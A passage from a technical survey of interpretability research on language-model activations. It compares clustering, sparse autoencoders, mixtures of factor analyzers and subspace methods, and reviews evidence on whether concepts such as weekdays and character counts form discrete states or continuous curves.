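of the variance. A choice among 16,384 centroids carries 14 bits of information. In 512 dimensions, the limit is 3.7 percent, because 14 bits cannot say much about 512 independent numbers. With a variance of 1 in each dimension, any two random points are about 32 units apart, give or take 1, so no centroid can be close to many of them. But if all the variance lies in 12 of the dimensions, the limit rises to 80 percent.

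The k-means scores show that Pythia-70M's activations are not spread evenly across all 512 dimensions. They do not show whether the activations form clusters or vary mostly along a few dimensions. The activations could also be made of separate sparse features, since k-means can explain 70 percent of the variance of 20 independent on-off features.

There is good evidence that the variance is concentrated in relatively few directions. At a middle layer of Pythia-70M, Delisle and Tan found 82 percent of the variance along a single direction, which is consistent with massive activations. The next 64 principal components explained about two-thirds of the rest, so 65 of the 512 directions held roughly 94 percent of the total. Ten clusters can explain almost all the variance along one line, leaving thousands of clusters for the other directions. However, the PCA and k-means experiments used different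 text, and some of the k-means scores are below 82 percent, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Comparing the activations with artificial data of the same covariance would show how much of the k-means score comes from the concentration of variance in a few dimensions alone. Heimersheim recognised the need for a random-data baseline and got 70 to 85 percent on a first attempt, but had not checked the code and warned readers not to trust the number. Random data could produce such a score if its variance were concentrated in a few dimensions, but not if it were spread evenly across all 512.

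On GPT-2, the SAE left 5 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 13 percent for clustering, but it also used many more bits to describe each activation. Choosing one of 3,072 centroids takes less than 12 bits. If the SAE also had 3,072 entries, choosing 32 of them would take about 253 bits, more than 20 times as many, and recording their strengths would take more. An SAE's entries may still be more useful than centroids, but explained variance alone cannot establish that.

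### Clustering image patches and words

Researchers have also used clustering to find categories that people can recognise, without trying to rebuild every activation. An early example is ACE, a method for image classifiers that Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2019. It cuts photographs of one class into patches, runs each patch through the network and clusters the resulting activations. Each cluster is a candidate concept, and a separate test estimates how sensitive the classifier's decision is to it. For photographs of basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball.

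In 2022, Fahim Dalvi and colleagues applied hierarchical clustering to word representations in BERT, an early transformer language model, and had people label the clusters. Clusters in lower layers mostly grouped words by form, such as shared endings, while those in higher layers more often grouped them by meaning. Many did not match standard linguistic categories, and some combined several properties, such as a part of speech and a topic. A combined cluster might be a real unit in the model, or it might be a combination of features that the model uses separately, as "red square" combines a colour and a shape.

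### Clustering the entries of a dictionary

Clustering an SAE's dictionary groups entries that point in similar directions. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* does this for SAEs trained on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. One cluster in GPT-2 contains 17 entries for compass directions, including four for "north" and its variants and five for "west". Another contains entries for days of the week and one for "yesterday". A third contains 11 entries that as a group respond mainly to recipes, although their automatic descriptions mention things as different as olive oil, punctuation and numerical values.

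These clusters suggest that an SAE can split one recognisable concept across several entries, so the number of entries is not a reliable estimate of the number of features. But HDBSCAN left most entries unclustered. It labelled over 90 percent of the Gemma entries as noise at every layer, and even at the best layer of GPT-2 it placed only about 35 percent in clusters. Most entries may not closely resemble any others, or they may form groups too loose for HDBSCAN to detect.

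### Clustering the steps of reasoning

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for categories of reasoning steps in nine "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 entries on the averages. An SAE this small works much like a clustering method, except that a sentence can belong to more than one category. Another language model then described each category from example sentences.

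Venhoff and colleagues compared different numbers of categories by having language models judge whether the descriptions identified the right sentences, covered all the sentences and differed from one another. The combined score rose with the number of categories but levelled off at around 10 to 20. When they retrained a 15-entry SAE from five random starts, an average of 93 percent of the entries in one run had a close match in another. In earlier work on large SAEs, the rate was about 30 percent. This stability makes the categories unlikely to be accidents of training. But it does not show that reasoning steps form separate groups, because k-means gives equally stable results on points spread evenly along a line.

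Venhoff and colleagues also tested whether the categories could help reproduce the models' behaviour. Each thinking model had been developed from a base model that lacked the extra reasoning training. The researchers let the base model write an answer and compared its choice of next token with the thinking model's. Where the two disagreed, they used the SAE to identify the thinking model's current category and steered the base model with a vector for that category. On mathematics problems, this closed about 76 percent of the performance gap for thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11 percent for those trained to imitate another model's reasoning.

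Venhoff and colleagues trained the steering vectors to make the base model's predictions match the thinking model's. They did not take the vectors directly from the SAE because an SAE finds directions that explain variance, and those may not be the directions that change behaviour. The experiment therefore suggests that the categories are useful for deciding when to steer some models, but another way of dividing up the sentences might have worked as well.

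## Clusters with their own local directions

K-means ignores all differences between activations in the same cluster, and PCA uses the same directions for every activation. Budd and colleagues avoided both limits by running a separate PCA within each cluster, but they tested this on only 100 points. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this idea to two language models. They used a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model that Zoubin Ghahramani and Geoffrey Hinton described in 1996.

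### The model

Factor analysis is a relative of PCA that treats each data point as the result of a few hidden factors plus noise. A mixture has many regions, each with its own centre and its own factors. If an activation x belongs to region k, the model assumes that

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the region's centroid. The columns of the matrix Wₖ are directions called loadings, and z lists how far the activation moves along each of them. The values in z follow a standard normal distribution, and ε is noise that is independent across coordinates. Each region is therefore a Gaussian with covariance Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances, shared by all regions. If a single coordinate varies a lot on its own, factor analysis can treat that variation as noise, whereas PCA would use a component for it.

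Shafran and colleagues took the starting centroids from k-means and set the starting loadings at random. They used gradient descent to adjust the centroids, loadings, noise variances and region frequencies πₖ to make the recorded activations as probable as possible under the model. Unlike k-means clusters, these regions can be long and thin. If the two parallel stripes that k-means cut in half are thin enough, a mixture fits them better with one region per stripe, each with a loading that runs along its stripe.

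To assign an activation, the method calculates each region's responsibility, which is the probability that the activation came from that region:

rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ),

where N is the height of the region's bell curve at x. An activation can be far from a centroid and still belong to its region, provided that it is displaced along the loadings. The best estimate of its position along them is

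ẑₖ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹ WₖᵀΨ⁻¹ (x − μₖ).

The reconstruction sums μₖ + Wₖẑₖ over all regions, weighted by responsibility. One region usually gets nearly all the weight, so the activation splits into a centroid, μₖ, and a local offset, Wₖẑₖ.

### One activation of the word "National"

One region in Llama-3.1-8B is centred on the token "National", which might appear in a phrase such as "National Hockey League".

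1. The value of πₖN is 99 times as large for the "National" region as for all the other regions together, so its responsibility is 0.99.
2. Subtracting the centroid from the activation leaves the offset.
3. Suppose the loadings are perpendicular and have length 3, and the noise variance is 1 in every coordinate. The position along each loading w is then w · (x − μ)/(9 + 1). If the dot products for the first three loadings are 1, 20 and −3, the positions are 0.1, 2 and −0.3. Ordinary projection would divide by 9 and give 2.2 for the second, but the model shrinks it slightly because part of the offset is probably noise.
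4. The reconstruction is μ + 0.1w₁ + 2w₂ − 0.3w₃, plus the terms for the remaining loadings.

To find out what these parts mean, Shafran and colleagues changed activations and recorded which tokens the model then favoured. Moving towards the centroid promoted words that often follow "National", such as "Association", "Institute" and "Museum". The first loading promoted "Register" and "Historic", the second "League", "Football" and "Hockey", and the third "Commission" and "Congress". So in this example, the centroid represents the word "National" and the offset represents the sporting context.

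Another region covers film and fiction genres. Its centroid promoted "thriller", "horror", "sitcom" and "romance", while separate loadings promoted words related to fantasy, television and spy stories.

### What the regions contain

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures at two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The mixtures had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with 10 loadings per region. Each mixture used 100 million residual-stream activations from The Pile, a large collection of text.

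A language model, GPT-5-mini, classified a sample of regions as narrow or broad using the passages that fitted each region best. Narrow regions contained a single token or a fixed pattern, such as the word "in", and broad ones covered a theme, such as emotions. As the number of regions grew, most became narrow in Gemma, but in Llama most were still broad even with 32,000. Loadings more often tracked form, such as capital letters or punctuation, in narrow regions and meaning in broad ones. The labels for loadings are less reliable than those for regions. Three people who labelled a sample of regions agreed perfectly, but their agreement on loadings was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

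Many themes spanned several regions. For example, happiness and surprise had separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. For each of 670 regions from the 8,000-region mixtures, GPT-5-mini judged whether each of the three nearest regions shared its theme. At least one did in 61 percent of cases, and all three did in 20 percent. A single region therefore often covers only part of a concept that a person would recognise, as a single SAE entry can.

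### Are the parts easier to interpret?

Shafran and colleagues compared their decomposition with that of public SAEs on 50 activations per method. They divided the total length of the interpretable parts by the total length of all the parts. This ratio averaged 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for the SAEs.

The two methods were tested differently. An SAE entry counted as interpretable if a language model judged that its published description fitted the passage. Poor descriptions can make SAE entries look worse than they are, as Wu and colleagues found in their benchmark. For the mixture's local offset, graduate students looked at the activations in the same region with the most similar offsets, and checked whether they shared a concept that the most distant ones lacked. Nearby activations usually come from similar text, so this test may be easier to pass. The centroid also tends to count heavily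 in the score, because its length includes whatever all activations share. The comparison shows that a mixture gives a person two parts to examine where an SAE gives many, but the gap between 0.96 and 0.29 probably exaggerates the difference in how meaningful those parts are.

The local directions clearly improve on clustering alone, since k-means with the same number of regions had 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error. The comparison with SAEs is less clear. Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs had lower error in every setting, but in their figures the largest mixture has lower error at two of the four layers. That mixture has 32,000 centroids and 320,000 loadings, compared with about 65,000 directions in the Gemma SAE.

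### Locating causal variables

A stricter test is whether a method can find the part of an activation that the network uses for a particular purpose. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests this by replacing part of one activation with the corresponding part from another input. If that part represents a place's continent, for example, the model's answer about the continent should change to match the other input. Its tasks include RAVEL, which covers the continent, country and language of places, and MCQA, where the variable to find is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

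All the methods use labelled examples at some stage. For PCA, SAEs and the mixture, a procedure called desiderata-based masking (DBM) learns which of the method's components to replace. DBM can also work directly on the activation's own coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the labels to learn the directions themselves. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that Shafran and colleagues report for each method at its best layer. They took the other methods' scores from the benchmark's creators.

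| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
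| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat PCA and SAEs on every fact about places and slightly beat DAS on continents. PCA did about as well as SAEs on places and 9 to 13 points better on answer position. In Llama, PCA also beat the mixture on answer position. Components ranked only by variance can therefore help find what a network uses, at least when labels are used to choose among them.

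Shafran and colleagues trained new, smaller mixtures for this comparison on the benchmark's own examples, with 25 or 50 regions for places and 100 or 250 for answer position. The SAEs were trained on general text, so some of the mixtures' advantage may come from their training data.

The researchers ran two more tests to see which part of the mixture mattered. When they let DBM use only the centroids in Gemma, the scores for places hardly changed (86, 64 and 59 percent), but accuracy on answer position fell from 80 to 39 percent. Ordinary factor analysis, which has no separate regions, matched the mixture on places but scored only about 35 percent on answer position in both models.

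For places, regions alone worked, and so did directions alone. The scores therefore don't show whether the continent is better described as a cluster or as a position along some directions. For answer position, the mixture needed its local directions. Shafran and colleagues conclude that it needed its regions too, but the evidence for this is weaker. The single factor analysis had only 25 or 50 directions, the same number as one region of the mixture. It may have failed because that was too few, since PCA also uses one set of directions for the whole space and scored 77.9 and 74.3 percent.

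### Steering towards a region

Shafran and colleagues added a multiple of an SAE entry to the activation x. A centroid is a location, so for centroids they instead moved x part of the way towards the centroid μ, replacing x with (1 − α)x + αμ for some α between 0 and 1. They tested 250 randomly chosen centroids or SAE entries per layer by having the model continue "I think that" at a range of strengths. Another language model rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept.

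In Gemma, the mixtures' median score was roughly twice that of the SAEs. In Llama it was about a third higher, and the results were weaker at the earlier layer. Using more regions gave no consistent benefit, and asking for the concept in a prompt worked better than any of these unsupervised methods. Each method steered towards its own concepts, using its own descriptions, so the mixtures may have had easier targets.

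In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested every method on the same six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They steered towards random points in the part of activation space that each method had identified, then scored the answers for concept, fluency, following the request and variety, since a good representation of animals should produce many different animals. In Gemma-3-1B, the mixture scored 1.40 out of 2 and the SAE 0.99. PCA, factor analysis and three other methods scored between 1.54 and 1.59, but they had the advantage of training on texts about each concept.

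Much of the benefit seems to come from having a centre. Choosing random points around a concept's average activation, with no learned directions, scored 1.39, almost the same as the mixture. This baseline did much worse in the three larger models, where the directions appear to matter more. The mixture was unreliable on days of the week, scoring between 1.34 and 1.55 in three models but only 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the SAE scored 1.40. Appapogu and colleagues used only one region per concept, so the mixture may do badly when a concept is spread over several regions.

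### Why a good fit does not prove that regions exist

Like k-means, a mixture can fit data that have no separate groups. *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012) describes such models as approximating curved shapes with local linear pieces. If activations are spread evenly around a circle, eight k-means clusters explain 95 percent of the variance. Giving each cluster one direction along its part of the circle raises this to 99.95 percent, even though the circle has no gaps and the boundaries between clusters could go anywhere.

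With 16 regions, the fit would be better still, and each region would cover half as much of the circle. The number of regions in a mixture is therefore a choice of how finely to divide the space, and one would expect a finer division to produce the shift towards narrow regions seen in Gemma. Shafran and colleagues describe the regions as locally straight pieces of curved structures and do not claim that they are isolated.

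The directions inside a region are also partly arbitrary. For any rotation Q, the loadings WQ give the same covariance as W, because (WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WWᵀ. In the genre region, replacing the television and spy loadings with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, would not change the fit. Factor analysis always has this problem, while PCA has it only when eigenvalues are equal. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the whole set of directions in a region as the meaningful unit, and present the words that individual loadings promote only as illustrations.

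A more basic difficulty is that a mixture explains each activation by one region, whereas superposition implies a sum of several features. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data built from 128 known features in a 128-dimensional space. Half the features were single directions and half were curved shapes such as circles and spheres. Each data point was the sum of four features. When they matched each feature to the region that best predicted its presence, the mixture explained 38 percent of that feature's variance on average. An SAE explained 53 percent, and their own method, an SAE variant that switches small groups of directions on and off together, explained 93 to 97 percent.

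The mixture had nevertheless learned useful directions. When Fel and colleagues kept those directions but rebuilt each point as a sum of contributions from several regions, the score rose to 88 percent. The test shows what goes wrong if activations are sums of this kind, but it is an assumption that activations in language models are. If that assumption is correct, a region may represent a common combination of features, like the "red square" cluster in the earlier example.

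### Subspaces that every activation shares

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides the dimensions of activation space instead of grouping the activations into clusters. The method rotates the space and splits it into perpendicular subspaces, each with many dimensions. Every activation has a position in every subspace, so one subspace could encode the current word and another the topic.

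The method assumes that features come in groups of mutually exclusive alternatives. For instance, the previous word can be "the" or "under" but not both. Suppose one group has three alternatives that lie along different lines in a horizontal plane, and another has two that lie along the vertical axis. Projected onto the horizontal plane, every activation falls on one of three lines, so it has close neighbours. Projected onto a plane that mixes the two groups, the activations spread out and their nearest neighbours are further away. The method therefore looks for the rotation that minimises each activation's distance to its nearest neighbour within each subspace. If two subspaces still share too much information, it merges them.

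Huang and Hahn ran five tests on GPT-2 small, based on mechanisms that earlier researchers had worked out. They replaced one subspace at a time with its value from another input and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces. On a scale where 0 means the effect is evenly spread and values near 1 mean that one subspace has almost all of it, their method averaged 0.71. Subspaces made from clusters of SAE directions averaged 0.56, and two ways of grouping principal components averaged 0.38 and 0.32. The 0.71 comes from the settings that did best on these same tests, so it may be somewhat inflated.

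They also gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a text claiming that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The model could complete a later sentence from the text ("Literature") or from what it had learned in training ("Physics"). One 256-dimensional subspace affected only the use of learned knowledge, and a 64-dimensional one affected only the use of the text. This separation is harder to explain as a by-product of fitting the activations, because the method had no information about either mechanism. However, the subspaces started with at least 32 dimensions, too many to isolate a simple variable such as sentiment, and some of the smaller subspaces had no clear meaning.

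## Whether activations form separate states or continuous curves

A mixture of regions can fit a circle closely whether activations spread evenly around it or cluster at a few points, so distinguishing separate states from a continuous curve requires other evidence. The days of the week have become the main test case.

If a network represents the days as a continuous ring, some inputs should produce activations between Monday and Tuesday, and these should mean something in between, such as late Monday night or uncertainty about which of the two days it is. Moving an activation gradually from Monday to Tuesday should also change the model's behaviour gradually. If the days are seven separate states, activations should stay near seven points, and activations in the gaps should have no meaning of their own. The same move should hardly change behaviour for most of the way, and then behaviour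 should switch.

Each of these tests can mislead. If half of the activations for some prompt are at Monday and half are at Tuesday, their average falls in the gap, where there are no activations. Behaviour can also change smoothly without any intermediate states, because the last step of a language model, the softmax, is a smooth function that turns a score for each possible next token into a probability. If Tuesday's score rises in four equal steps from 4 below Monday's to 4 above it, Tuesday's share of their combined probability goes from 2 percent to 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent.

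### How researchers found the weekday circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circle by clustering the dictionaries of SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped entries that point in similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and ran PCA on the results. Two entries could span the plane of a circle, but both would usually have to be active at once, so an SAE incurs a lower sparsity penalty by learning many entries that point to different parts of the circle. Neighbouring entries are similar enough for clustering to group them.

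In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. In Mistral, the days and months also formed circles. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first tracked how strongly the whole group was active.

Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if rotating or shifting its coordinates can split it into simpler parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog. Otherwise, it is irreducible. A circle is irreducible. Its coordinates are the cosine and sine of an angle, which are not independent because a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0, and both are active at most angles.

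Real activations never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. One is the least information that the two coordinates share across all rotations. The other is the largest share of the points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line, and this share is low for an irreducible feature. The days ranked 9th among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 on a combination of the two scores, the years 15th and the months 28th.

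A feature can be irreducible without being continuous. For example, seven isolated points on a circle can be irreducible, because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other. The days of the week appeared at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. The researchers then moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mostly on the angle. GPT-2 also has a circle but solved only 8 problems, so having the circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

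Engels and colleagues also looked for points between the days, using phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In Mistral, the early version moved towards Sunday and the late version towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle can represent time continuously, but a plot of positions does not show whether the model uses these small movements.

### Steering around the circle

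Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested the curve by steering along it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer. They then drew a smooth closed curve (a spline) through the seven averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average outputs, each described by the probabilities of the seven days and of everything else.

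Distances between days along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve. For straight-line distances between activations, the correlation was 0.89. The difference was larger for months, with correlations of 0.89 along the curve and 0.53 in a straight line.

The researchers then steered from one day to another in 50 small steps. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they followed the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint tokens that are not days sometimes became more probable than any day. Across days, months, letters and ages, curved steering kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs than straight steering did. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would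 produce a chosen sequence of normal outputs, and the paths they found bent much like the fitted curve.

This is good evidence that the circular arrangement matters for controlling the model. It is weaker evidence of continuity. The curved route passes through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the output should favour those days in turn even if the points between the centroids have no meaning. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, describes seven clusters in a circle with a path fitted through them.

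Better evidence for continuity comes from a small network that Wurgaft and colleagues trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley, because the car's position is continuous. Steering the activations along the curve produced frames in which the car moved steadily uphill, whereas steering them in a straight line produced a blurred car that then jumped to its destination. These frames are more convincing than the numerical comparison for this network, because the researchers calculated its "output" probabilities from distances between activations, which guarantees some agreement between the activation and output curves.

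### Activation plateaus

Steps in a model's behaviour also occur with inputs other than weekdays. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) report in *Activation plateaus* that when researchers gradually move an activation from its value for one input to its value for another, later layers may barely respond for most of the way, but change rapidly somewhere in the middle. The plateaus are the stretches where later layers barely respond.

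Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions of activation space where small changes hardly affect the output, but at the boundaries the output is highly sensitive to them. The regions emerged during training and became better defined with more training and in larger models. They also seemed much larger than the polytopes that Black and colleagues proposed as units, so one stable region probably contains many polytopes.

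Nobody has established what causes plateaus. One proposal is that they correct errors, because superposition produces small false readings and a network that suppressed these would make fewer mistakes. But any accurate model has to give the same answer to slightly different versions of an input, with or without superposition, so plateaus alone do not confirm this proposal.

It is also unclear which parts of a transformer produce them. MLPs are one candidate, but Shinkle considers it plausible that attention also contributes. Attention uses a softmax to set how much information it takes from each earlier token. When a token's score is far below the others, its share is close to zero, so lowering the score further changes almost nothing.

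*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found plateaus around real activations but not around artificial ones made by adding SAE entries together. If SAE entries were the units that a network makes robust to noise, we would expect plateaus around the artificial activations too. Either the entries are not those units, or real activations combine them in ways that the artificial ones did not reproduce.

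### Seven spokes

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) used plateaus to test whether the weekday ring is continuous. They fitted a curve through seven centroids, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, but took the activations from sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". They also steered at the name of the day in layer 2, so that most of the network could still process the change. As they moved the activation around the ring at a constant speed, Llama 3.1 8B's output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer.

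They then measured sensitivity at points on and around the ring using the Jacobian, a table of how fast each coordinate at layer 28 changes when each coordinate at layer 2 changes slightly. The square root of the sum of its squared entries combines the sensitivity in every direction into one number. This number had seven low points, one at each day, and the low areas extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

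The size of the effect depends on the direction of movement. Along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between the days as at them, but for all directions combined it was only 12 percent more sensitive. Mistral 7B was 6.7 times as sensitive along the ring and 30 percent more sensitive for all directions combined. GPT-2 XL was only 1.3 times as sensitive along the ring and showed almost no difference for all directions combined. These results are clear evidence of steps between days in Llama and Mistral, but only modest evidence that the space between days is unusual in general.

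To test whether the gaps represent time of day, Gupta and colleagues used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 different hours. The first principal component mainly tracked the hour, while the second and third contained the weekday ring. Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8 percent) lay outside the plane of the ring. Within the plane, early hours moved activations towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had seen. But the shift was never more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

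A steering experiment showed that these shifts had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day, changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance along the direction outside the ring that separates "late" from "early" changed the prediction by 1.1 hours when the movement was towards "late" and 1.8 hours when it was towards "early". So the model represents time of day, but not by position on the weekday ring.

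The gaps might instead represent uncertainty between days, but a model that used the ring this way would confuse "Monday or Wednesday" with "Tuesday", which lies halfway between them. Gupta and colleagues tested the idea with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying how strongly each sentence favoured one day. As the two days became more equally likely, activations moved inwards along one day's spoke rather than around the ring, ending 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations were on that day's spoke.

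Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. The evidence is clearest for pairs of days two or three apart, because the spokes of neighbouring days are too close for the two groups to separate cleanly.

In natural text, activations can fall between two days because of the context, without representing an intermediate day. The researchers took 49,678 excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day. Activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so many activations fell between days. The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven resulting activations. The spread fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared. The earlier text had mostly shifted all seven days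 together, without moving Monday towards Tuesday.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the smooth results of Wurgaft and colleagues to steering at layer 28. That layer is close to the output, so changes there pass almost directly into the scores for each token. When Gupta and colleagues used the same arithmetic questions but steered at the named day in layer 2, the steps returned. The two experiments also differed in what they changed, since layer 2 contains the day in the question and layer 28 contains the answer at the position where the model is about to give it.

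The result covers only one concept, which has just seven values, and Gupta and colleagues suggest testing continuous concepts such as colour. Having the names of the days as possible outputs also explains part of the effect, since excluding them made the overall signal much weaker, though seven peaks remained. Because the cause of plateaus is unknown, low sensitivity may not reliably indicate where real activations lie. But the tests of time and uncertainty, which do not depend on plateaus, also favour seven states in calendar order.

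### Counting the characters in a line

The days of the week are likely to look discrete because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. A quantity with many closely spaced values is more likely to look continuous. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines one such quantity, the number of characters in the current line of text, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. Some documents, such as source code and old emails, break their lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break in them, the model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width and determine whether the next word will fit. Its input does not state how long each token is.

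Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95 percent of the variance among these averages, which formed a twisting curve. A linear probe predicted the count with an explained variance of 0.985, so someone who used only a probe might have concluded that the model stores the count along a single direction.

A curve that bends through a few dimensions separates the counts while keeping their vectors at similar lengths. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions, and putting all the counts on one straight line would either require very long vectors or leave the points too close together to distinguish.

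The bends also help the model compare two numbers. As a simplified example, suppose the model stores a count i as the point (cos ωi, sin ωi) and a line width k as (cos ωk, sin ωk), with ω small enough that the points do not go all the way around the circle. Rotating the first point by an angle ωe and taking its dot product with the second gives

cos(ω(i + e − k)),

which is highest when exactly e characters remain. With only one dimension, the model could multiply i by k, but the product would just keep growing.

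Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that do something similar with the real curves. The cosine similarity between a count and a line width was at most about 0.25 before a head's transformation, and close to 1 afterwards for widths slightly larger than the count. One head's output might be similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the combined outputs of several heads with different offsets differ between the two.

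Two interventions showed that the model uses the curve. In the first, removing the six-dimensional subspace made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the second, the researchers took a text whose last line had 42 characters so far and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for a different count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break or the word "aluminum". Both tests gave similar results for the model's estimate of how many characters remained.

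This is much better evidence for a continuous code than the weekday ring is. Intermediate counts occur in ordinary text, and substituting one count for another changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Probes for the count were typically wrong by about 5 characters, which suggests that the activations for neighbouring counts overlap instead of forming 150 separate groups. But the substitutions moved activations from one whole number to another, so they test what the positions mean better than they test whether the model responds smoothly between them.

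Continuous structure may also have more than one dimension. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a map of the night sky in seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is" with 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They then predicted each object's position on a sphere using a linear regression on the top eight principal components, trained on all the other objects. In six of the models, the highest share of variance explained ranged from 65 to 85 percent, and the lowest median error ranged from 12 to 21 degrees. For comparison, a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

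The map was much weaker with prompts that did not ask about nearby objects. Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested only whether they could read positions from the activations, not whether the models use those positions. Models can output celestial coordinates far more accurately than this map would allow, so the map's role is unclear. The test used separate objects, so it does not show that points between them have a meaning.

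### How sparse autoencoders break up curves

SAEs can make a continuous curve look like a set of separate features, because each dictionary entry responds to one stretch of the curve. K-means similarly divides an evenly filled circle into clusters.

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the character count before they found the curve. The features came from a dictionary learned by a method related to the SAE. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and usually two were active at once. Combining neighbouring features reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near the features. If the activations had jumped between ten states, the average activations would have followed straight segments between those states, but the averages followed a smoother path.

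Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing. The features were useful because the team had made little progress with probes alone and did not know which quantities to look for. But the feature description splits one simple operation, the rotation of a curve, into many interactions between pairs of features. The researchers call this extra complication a "complexity tax".

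Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe three ways a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could represent a curve. It could use the same few entries for the whole curve and change only their strengths. It could use a separate entry for each part of the curve, which they call shattering. Between these is dilution, in which many entries overlap and no small group covers the curve. In tests on artificial data, the result depended on how many entries could be active at once.

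Five types of SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B all showed dilution. They needed many more entries to rebuild a curve than the number of dimensions the curve occupied, even though they explained over 85 percent of the variance. Some entries for calendar years responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Entries for days of the week tended to respond to single days. An SAE could learn such single-day entries from either seven separate states or a continuous ring, so they do not help decide between the two.

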